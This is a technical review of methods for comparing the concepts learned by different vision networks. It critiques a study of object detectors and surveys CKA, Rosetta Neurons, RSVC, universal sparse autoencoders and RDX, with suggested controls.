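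On CelebA, the five concepts from one layer of each detector matched one to one across all three detectors. These concepts were named "hair", "upper face", "lower face", "neck" and "background". Varying the cut-off for YOLOv5 and SSD changed the matches for the upper and lower face least. Other combinations of layers worked less well, and some concepts had several possible matches or none.

On MS COCO, even the best layers had only some concepts in common. The researchers could name three of these, "legs", "head" and "background", while some of the other concepts made no sense to them. They attribute this to the variety of the images and recommend uniform datasets such as CelebA for this kind of comparison.

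For SFSS, they fitted vectors to synthetic images made from patches, as described earlier. One set of concepts consisted of legs, head and torso from MS COCO, and the other of hair, upper face, lower face and neck from CelebA. The test images for both sets were 200 photographs from MS COCO. There were three main findings:

- Similarity mostly followed relative depth. In a comparison of all 21 convolutional layers of SSD with all 55 of YOLOv5, the highest values lay along the diagonal, so early layers resembled early layers and late ones resembled late ones.
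- The face concepts gave higher similarity than the body parts, and over a wider range of layers. The researchers suggest that this is because face parts are simpler.
- MobileNetV3 resembled the other backbones in two separate regions. On a scale of sampled layers from 0 to 10, these were layers 0–3 and 5–8.

The researchers conclude that CNNs learn similar concepts at similar relative depths, regardless of architecture. They present the similarities only as heatmaps and include no baseline from untrained networks or shuffled images.

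### Analysis: do the detectors share concepts?

The researchers chose the best-matching layers by inspecting masks and heatmaps. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this kind of search inflates similarity, because the best of many scores is high even if the networks have nothing in common. For example, if the 25 similarities between two sets of five concepts were random, the five concepts in one set would all have different best matches in the other with probability 5! / 5⁵ = 3.8%. About four of 100 independent pairs of layers would then appear to match one to one.

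However, the CelebA matches are also consistent across three networks. The "hair" concept in YOLOv5 matches "hair" in both other detectors, and those two "hair" concepts also match each other. If similarities were random, the chance of all five concepts matching this way would be about 1 in 2 million for any three layers. A search through 1,000 combinations of layers would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such a case, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

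A more serious problem is that faces occupy similar positions in the CelebA images. Hair is usually near the top and the neck near the bottom, so two concepts that always marked the top of the image would overlap well even if neither detected hair. Shuffling the images would reveal this. If masks from different photographs overlap almost as much as masks from the same photograph, the match depends mainly on position. Uniform images make concepts easier to name but make this problem worse.

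The "background" match is particularly weak evidence. Two unrelated masks that each cover a share p of the image have an IoU of about p / (2 − p), which is 0.33 for half the image and 0.67 for 80% of it. Networks can also separate objects from their background without any training. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (Cao and Wu, 2021), a ResNet-50 with random weights located the object in 48.2% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 51.9% for a trained one. The method added up all channels and marked the positions above the average. Cao and Wu suspect it works because plain backgrounds produce more zeros in the activation map.

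A difference in mask resolution can also lower the score for concepts that match. If one layer has 8 × 8 positions and another has 4 × 4, and each detects the same small head at a single position, the coarser mask covers four times the area, so the IoU can't exceed 0.25. A low UCS may therefore reflect a difference in map size.

All three detectors learned from the same images and labels, which could have led them to similar concepts. The study can therefore show that different architectures sometimes learn similar concepts from the same data, but not what would happen with other data.

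A much larger study supports a weaker version of the claim. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models, including YOLOv5s, VGG16 and MobileNetV3. They ran 22,248 images of objects through each model and measured how similar the images were in the second-to-last layer. They then split these similarities into 50 dimensions per model, where each dimension lists how strongly every image belongs to it, and paired the dimensions of different models one to one. After a correction for chance, the dimension that recurred most consistently scored 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match in every other model. Separate runs on the same model typically reached 0.84. Untrained networks scored close to the minimum.

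The dimensions that recurred across models were also much easier to understand. People found no clear meaning in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, but in only 4% of those that recurred most. This is consistent with the MS COCO results, where the detectors shared some recognizable concepts and had others with no counterpart.

Mahner and colleagues found no significant effect of architecture among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task. They estimated that architecture explains 7% of the differences between models, but the uncertainty range reached 29%, so a moderate effect remains possible. Training on a narrow set of images did seem to matter. Of four networks that differed only in their training data, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

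It is still reasonable to conclude that different architectures can learn some of the same concepts. The consistent matches for parts of the face are promising evidence that the three detectors do, but a test needs to rule out position as the explanation.

### Analysis: does similarity follow depth?

Chance is less of a concern for SFSS. With 200 test images, the correlation between two unrelated series is typically within about 0.07 of zero, and the highest of 1,155 independent correlations would be only about 0.23. The bigger risk is that both networks respond to the same simple property of the images, such as the size of the person or the amount of texture.

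Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed a similar problem with an index that compares whole layers. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-18. The first layers of the two random networks had a similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the first layers of the trained network and a version retrained on other images. After they corrected for how similar the images themselves were, the similarity was 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. The effect of image similarity was strongest in early layers, so the high similarity between early layers in the detector study may have little to do with learned concepts.

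Other studies support the depth pattern. Kornblith and colleagues found that corresponding layers of CNNs with different depths resembled each other, as though the extra layers of a deeper network had been inserted between the existing ones. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites a comparison of several dozen language models in which layers at the same relative depth tended to be similar, although model family and training task also affected similarity. But the pattern doesn't hold for every pair of architectures. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled only about the lowest quarter of a vision transformer's layers.

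The detector study's own UCS results also fit the rule poorly. These are the positions of the best-matching layers on the study's scale from 0 to 10:

| Detector | CelebA | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 3 | 4 |
| SSD | between 5 and 6 | 6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 9 | 9 |

Part of the discrepancy arises because the researchers measured YOLOv5's depth past its backbone, into layers that merge maps of different sizes. Within the backbone alone, the matching YOLOv5 layers are also late. Relative depth is therefore well defined only once researchers have decided where each network begins and ends. Even then, a layer's best match may be at a noticeably different relative depth.

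The two regions in MobileNetV3 may also depend on which layers the researchers sampled. They attribute the two regions to the network's inverted residual blocks, which they think pass on information about concepts more effectively. But the sampled layers lie inside those blocks and may hold only the change a block makes to its input, not the complete activation. Kornblith and colleagues found that the outputs of different ResNet blocks resembled one another, but the activations inside the blocks did not.

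In the standard version of MobileNetV3, sampled layer 4 lies in the gap between the two regions and holds only a change, while layer 5 holds a complete activation. This could be part of the reason similarity recovers at layer 5, but it can't be all of it, because layers 2 and 3 also hold only changes and still belong to the first region. Repeating the comparison with block outputs would show whether the gap is real.

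The finding about simpler concepts is the weakest of the three. The researchers took the face patches from the YOLOv5 layer that had matched the other detectors best in the UCS experiment, so they had already selected these concepts for being shared. They took the body-part patches from three YOLOv5 layers chosen for other reasons. Parts of a face also tend to appear together, so all four face vectors may respond mainly to whether a face is visible. Either effect could raise the similarity even if the face concepts are no simpler. Since all the patches came from YOLOv5, comparing SSD with Faster R-CNN is the fairer test.

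### Controls for a repeat

A new version of the study should include the following controls:

1. **Untrained networks.** Run the whole procedure, including mining and fitting, on each architecture with random weights. Compare two untrained networks with each other as well as with trained ones.
2. **Shuffled images.** Pair each image's result in one network with a different image's result in the other, and repeat the search for the best layers after every shuffle, as Gröger and colleagues recommend.
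3. **Separate images for choosing layers.** Select the best layers on one set of images and report their similarity on another.
4. **An upper limit.** Train each architecture several times from different starting weights and compare the copies. Mine the same layer more than once too, since ICE can give different concepts in each run.
5. **Different training data.** Train each architecture on at least two datasets, so that the effects of data and architecture can be separated.
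6. **Mismatched concepts.** Compare the "head" vector in one network with the "legs" vector in the other. If they agree almost as well as the two "head" vectors, the measure is probably picking up a general property of the images.
7. **Independent examples.** Fit the vectors to hand-labelled photographs, or take equal numbers of patches from every network.
8. **Comparable masks.** Reduce all maps to the same resolution before making masks, and report the results for several cut-offs. Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest comparing the maps without a cut-off.
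9. **Comparable layers.** Use block outputs, and define the start and end of each backbone before looking at the results.
10. **Blind matching.** Show people a concept's strongest images from one network and ask them to pick its partner in the other from several candidates. Dhimoila and colleagues used a test of this kind with two candidates, and people chose correctly more often for concepts that their measure rated as well aligned.

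The results should include the numbers for each concept as well as the average, because a middling SFSS can come from close agreement on one concept and almost none on another.

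## Finding the concepts that two networks share or lack

The detector study compared networks by concepts that the researchers had mined or labelled beforehand. Researchers can also compare two whole feature spaces without choosing concepts, but the result is a single number. Several newer methods try to identify the concepts that account for that number.

### Why one number isn't enough

The best-known index for whole feature spaces is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, still counts it among the most widely used. The calculation has three steps:

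1. Run the same images through both networks and subtract each channel's mean.
2. In each network, compute the dot product of the activations for every pair of images. This gives a table of how similar the images are to one another.
3. Treat each table as one long list and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists.

If X and Y hold the centred activations, with one row per image and one column per channel, this is the same as

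CKA = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| × |YᵀY|)

where |…| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 0 if no channel of one network is correlated with any channel of the other, and 1 if the two tables are proportional. Swapping or rotating the channels doesn't change it.

Suppose that network A represents both "animal" and "striped", B only "animal" and C only "striped":

| Image | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
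| tiger | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| lion | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| striped shirt | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| plain shirt | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |

The tiger's dot products with the four images are 2, 0, 0 and −2 in A, and 1, 1, −1 and −1 in B. Over the full tables, CKA between A and B is 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 0.71. CKA between A and C is also 0.71, although C lacks a different concept than B does.

CKA also gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, so it can be high even when one network lacks a concept that the other has. If A's first channel were three times as large, CKA between A and B would rise to 0.99, even though B still contains no information about stripes.

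CKA is much better than older similarity indices at finding corresponding layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a CNN from different starting weights and looked for each layer's most similar layer in the other copies. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while the best of the older indices did so 45.4% of the time. However, the copies shared only part of their feature spaces. In a late layer with 64 channels, the shared part had about ten dimensions, one for each class the networks had to recognize.

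*From Layers to Networks* (2026) combines several layers into one comparison and tests whether the result tracks differences in the networks' accuracy and output. This method outperformed the existing indices in several settings, but the best way to combine layers depended on the architecture, and the method doesn't identify any concepts.

### Matching single channels

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for channels that respond to the same things in different networks. They used five recognition networks, including CNNs and transformers trained with class labels, captions or no labels at all, and three generators, which are networks that create images. They matched one generator at a time with the recognition networks:

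1. Generate 1,600 images and record every channel in every layer of each network.
2. Enlarge the maps to the same size and compute the correlation between each generator channel and each recognition channel, over all images and positions.
3. Keep a pair only if each channel is among the other's five best matches.
4. Keep the generator channels that have a partner in every recognition network, and group those that resemble one another.

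This typically gave about 50 concepts per dataset. For photographs of tench, a type of fish, the concepts included the fish and the angler's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours and shading.

The filter in step 3 sets no minimum correlation. If all similarities between two networks with equally many channels were random, about half of the channels would still be in a pair where each is the other's best match. Pairs are therefore weak evidence of shared concepts without a baseline from untrained networks. The heatmaps are more convincing because they often mark the same object part in every network, but they can also mislead. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, two networks responded where the tongue would normally be.

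To test whether the matches are useful, Dravid and colleagues searched for the generator input that best reproduces a given photograph. Requiring matched channels to respond alike raised the reconstructions' average signal-to-noise ratio from 14.0 to 15.4 decibels over 5,000 photographs. They also removed the beer from a glass in an image by searching for an input that lowered the matching channel's activation. But neither test measures the recognition networks' predictions, so the results don't show that those networks rely on the matched concepts.

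Matching single channels also misses concepts that are spread over several channels. In the made-up two-channel layer, a head activates both channels. A channel from another network that responds only to heads has a correlation of 0.58 with each of them, but 0.82 with their sum.

Dravid and colleagues couldn't find matching units in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows matched units between diffusion transformers and image encoders at five sizes, up to about four billion parameters, so the earlier failure doesn't extend to all diffusion models.

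### Predicting one network's concepts from the other

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, use all the channels of the other network at once. Their method, RSVC, works on one class at a time:

1. Collect images that either network assigns to the class, and cut each into 16 patches.
2. In each network, mine ten concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation or a variant of it, and compute each concept's score for every patch.
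3. Fit a linear model that predicts a concept's scores in network A from the activations of network B, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.
4. On new images, compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual scores.

Predicting A's concepts from B's activations makes the result depend less on how the factorisation divides those activations. Suppose A has one concept for a dog's ears and snout, and B has a separate concept for each. If ears and snouts vary independently and equally strongly, A's concept has a correlation of only 0.71 with either of B's, but a linear model can add the two and reach 1. In tests on real networks, the measured similarity was usually higher with the linear model than with direct matching.

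Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested RSVC on a difference they had created. They trained two ResNet-18 networks to recognize birds in photographs, some of which contained a small pink square. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the images of a single species, the common eider. For the other, it appeared on half the images of every species, so it did not help identify the species. The second network's activations barely predicted the first network's "pink square" concept but predicted two other eider concepts very well.

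They then compared ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, a small vision transformer with a large one, ResNet-50 with the small transformer, and DINO with MAE, two transformers pretrained without labels. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. One exception was a ResNet-50 concept for hands lifting a barbell. The small transformer's predictions were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people near the equipment, so it apparently had no separate feature for the lifting hands. Looking at these errors is important because two concepts can be strongest on the same images and still differ on the rest.

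#### Do the unshared concepts affect predictions?

To test how differences between two networks' concepts affect a network's output, RSVC replaces one concept's scores in network A with scores predicted from network B, rebuilds A's activations and runs A's final layer. For comparison, it does the same with scores predicted from A's own activations. The less similar an important concept was between the networks, the more A's output changed. Replacing unimportant concepts had little effect.

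Much of this pattern follows from the calculation. With a linear final layer, the change in a class's output equals the error in the concept's score times the layer's weight for that concept, and the same weight determines the concept's importance. The test is still useful for finding unshared concepts that matter to A, but it doesn't show that they explain why A and B classify an image differently, because B may reach the same answer from other features.

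#### How similar are two copies of one network?

The similarity between two networks is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two copies of the same network would be. Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned DINO and MAE on bird photographs and found an average similarity of 0.80 between them, compared with 0.89 between two copies of DINO fine-tuned with different random seeds. About half of the gap between 0.80 and a perfect score appears even between copies. These copies started from the same pretrained weights, so copies trained entirely separately might differ more.

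Leaving 169 classes of waterbirds out of the training data produced only slightly more unshared concepts in a ResNet-18, while adding photographs of cars produced many more. Requesting 20 concepts instead of 10 disproportionately increased the number with low similarity, so a count of "unique" concepts partly depends on how many are requested.

### Learning one dictionary for several networks

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid matching altogether by learning a single list of concepts for all the networks. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but concept 17, for example, has the same position in every network's list of scores. Each training step works as follows:

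1. Pick one network at random and encode its activations for a batch of images, keeping only the highest scores.
2. Use these scores to reconstruct the activations of every network, including the one picked.
3. Add up all the reconstruction errors, and adjust the encoder and decoder of the network picked in step 1.

Researchers trained a single dictionary of 6,144 concepts for the vision transformers DINOv2, SigLIP (trained to match images with text) and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. The dictionary explained 77% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in the ViT's. Autoencoders trained separately on each network explained about 80%, 70% and 70%, so sharing a dictionary loses some information. Concept scores from one network could also partly reconstruct the activations of the others.

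To find out which concepts are shared, Thasarathan and colleagues count how often each one is active in each network:

firing entropy = −Σ p log p / log(number of networks)

Here p is a network's share of all the times the concept is active. The entropy is 1 if a concept is active equally often in three networks, 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. The observed entropies had peaks at 1, with more than 1,000 concepts, and at about 0.6.

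Networks can detect a concept in different places even when its entropy is 1, so a second measure gives the share of a concept's activations in one network that occur in all three at once. This share was between 50% and 80% for the roughly 100 most important concepts. Over the 1,000 most important, it averaged 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP. So even for important concepts, the three networks usually don't all detect the concept in the same places.

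The researchers also report that shared concepts are the most important ones. Among concepts often active in all three networks at once, the number of joint activations correlated with importance at 0.89. But they calculate importance from the concept's average score, which tends to rise when the concept is active more often, so part of the correlation results from the calculation itself. Importance here also measures a concept's contribution to the reconstruction, not to the network's predictions.

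#### What a shared dictionary leaves out

Very few concepts were active in only one network, but the training favours shared concepts, so the networks may have more concepts of their own than this result suggests. Each concept takes up one of a limited number of scores, and a concept that helps to reconstruct all three networks reduces three errors, while a concept unique to one network reduces only one. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

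The surviving unique concepts fit what is known about the networks. Some of DINOv2's responded to converging lines, tilted views and the corners of boxes. One of SigLIP's responded to both star shapes and the printed word "star", which makes sense for a network trained on images and text.

The dictionary also differed from those of autoencoders trained on each network alone. Only 38% of its concept vectors for the ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. However, ordinary sparse autoencoders also differ from one run to the next, which could produce much the same result. Fel and colleagues found a mean similarity of only 0.54 between runs on DINOv2. Comparing two autoencoders trained separately on the same network, for each of the three networks,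 would show how much overlap to expect.

A successor, *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), represents private concepts separately from shared ones. Its shared concepts include clouds, children and the layout of whole scenes, while the private ones depend strongly on the network. This separation addresses the bias towards shared concepts, but a private concept still needs to recur in a second training run before it counts as a real difference.

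### Searching directly for differences

When two networks are very similar, mining each one separately tends to return the same concepts twice. The developers of RSVC therefore proposed another method, RDX, which ignores what the networks have in common. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, look for groups of images that are close together in network A but far apart in network B:

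1. In each network, rank all other images by their distance from each image. The nearest has rank 1.
2. For each pair of images, compare the rank a in network A with the rank b in network B:

difference = tanh(γ × (a − b) / min(a, b))

3. Turn the differences into strengths of connection, so that pairs closer in A than in B have strong links, and divide the images into clusters.
4. Drop the cluster with the weakest links, and show nine strongly linked images from each of the others.

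Dividing by the smaller rank gives near neighbours more weight. With γ = 0.1, a pair with ranks 1 and 101 gets a difference of −1.00, while a pair with ranks 500 and 600 gets −0.02, although the ranks in each pair differ by 100. The tanh function keeps all values between −1 and 1.

In one test, the researchers compared an early version of a small CNN, which recognized 94% of handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, with the final version, which recognized 98%. Matrix factorisation gave nearly identical sets of images for both. RDX found groups of unusual 3s, 5s and 8s that only the early version confused. In another test, they represented bird photographs by 112 concept scores and removed the score for "spotted wing". RDX returned groups that mixed birds with and without spots, while factorisation returned groups unrelated to spots.

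Kondapaneni and colleagues also measured how many image pairs within each group are closer together in the network the group came from than in the other. RDX did better than k-means, factorisation and sparse autoencoders in every experiment. This comparison favours RDX, which selects images by almost the same criterion, so the tests with known differences are better evidence.

#### Differences that may not matter

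Two networks can contain the same information but give it different weight. To check for this, RDX can first fit a linear transformation that makes one network's activations as similar as possible to the other's, as measured by CKA. In a comparison of CLIP with a version fine-tuned on photographs of plants and animals, RDX no longer found a group of maples in autumn colours after this step. Both networks could represent the group, but the fine-tuned one gave it less weight.

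The remaining differences may still have little effect on classification. On photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, DINO formed groups such as "primates behind a fence", whereas DINOv2 grouped the images more by species. Yet linear classifiers fitted to DINO and DINOv2 were 91.8% and 92.1% accurate, respectively.

The fine-tuned CLIP was more accurate on maples than the original (79.6% against 75.2%), and the researchers checked individual groups of images. In one group of mostly silver maples, the fine-tuned network's classifier got eight of nine images right and the original's got four. In a group of sugar maples, they got seven and five respectively. Both classifiers did reasonably well on two other groups. With nine images per group, these gaps could easily be due to chance, so researchers should test a group on more images of the same kind before using it to explain a difference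 in accuracy.

RDX returns a fixed number of groups, usually three or five, for any pair of networks, so it too needs a baseline from two copies of the same network trained with different seeds. It also can't easily represent a gradual property such as roundness, which it would split into separate groups.

### Before calling a concept unique

If a concept mined from network A has no match in network B, B may lack the concept, or the concept may be an accident of the mining. Researchers should first check that the concept recurs when they mine A again. They should then compare the concept's similarity to B with how well A's own activations predict the concept on new images, because no other network can be expected to predict it much better.

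The concept may also be in another layer of B, or B may represent it in a way that a linear model can't detect. For a concept with a clear name, the most direct check is to collect labelled examples and fit a concept vector in each of several layers of B. If these vectors detect the concept in new images, B contains it, even though the matching method missed it.

Matches also need checking on more than one kind of image. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested 46 image encoders on concepts such as number, age and "clean" or "dirty". Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, nearly all the networks had a clear direction for a change like two to three. But several had separate directions for the same change in digits and in hand gestures. Two networks could therefore appear to share a concept when compared on digits but not when compared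 on gestures.

### Which method to use

| Question | Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How similar are two layers overall? | CKA | concepts that account for little of the variance |
| Do single channels in several networks respond to the same thing? | Rosetta Neurons | concepts spread over several channels |
| Does network B contain a concept mined in network A? | RSVC | concepts that the mining failed to find in A |
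| Which concepts do several networks have in common? | universal sparse autoencoder | concepts that only one network has |
| Which images does only one network treat as similar? | RDX | gradual properties, and anything the networks share |
| Do both networks contain a concept chosen beforehand? | labelled concept vectors in each network | concepts that nobody thought to label |

The methods' running times differ widely. On a single graphics card, RDX took 33 seconds for 5,000 images, RSVC took about 20 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the universal autoencoder took about three days to train. It makes sense to start with RDX, on the classes where two CNNs differ in accuracy, to find out why one makes mistakes that the other avoids. Researchers can then name the groups RDX finds, fit labelled concept vectors in both networks, and change the concept in real images to see whether only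 one network's predictions change.
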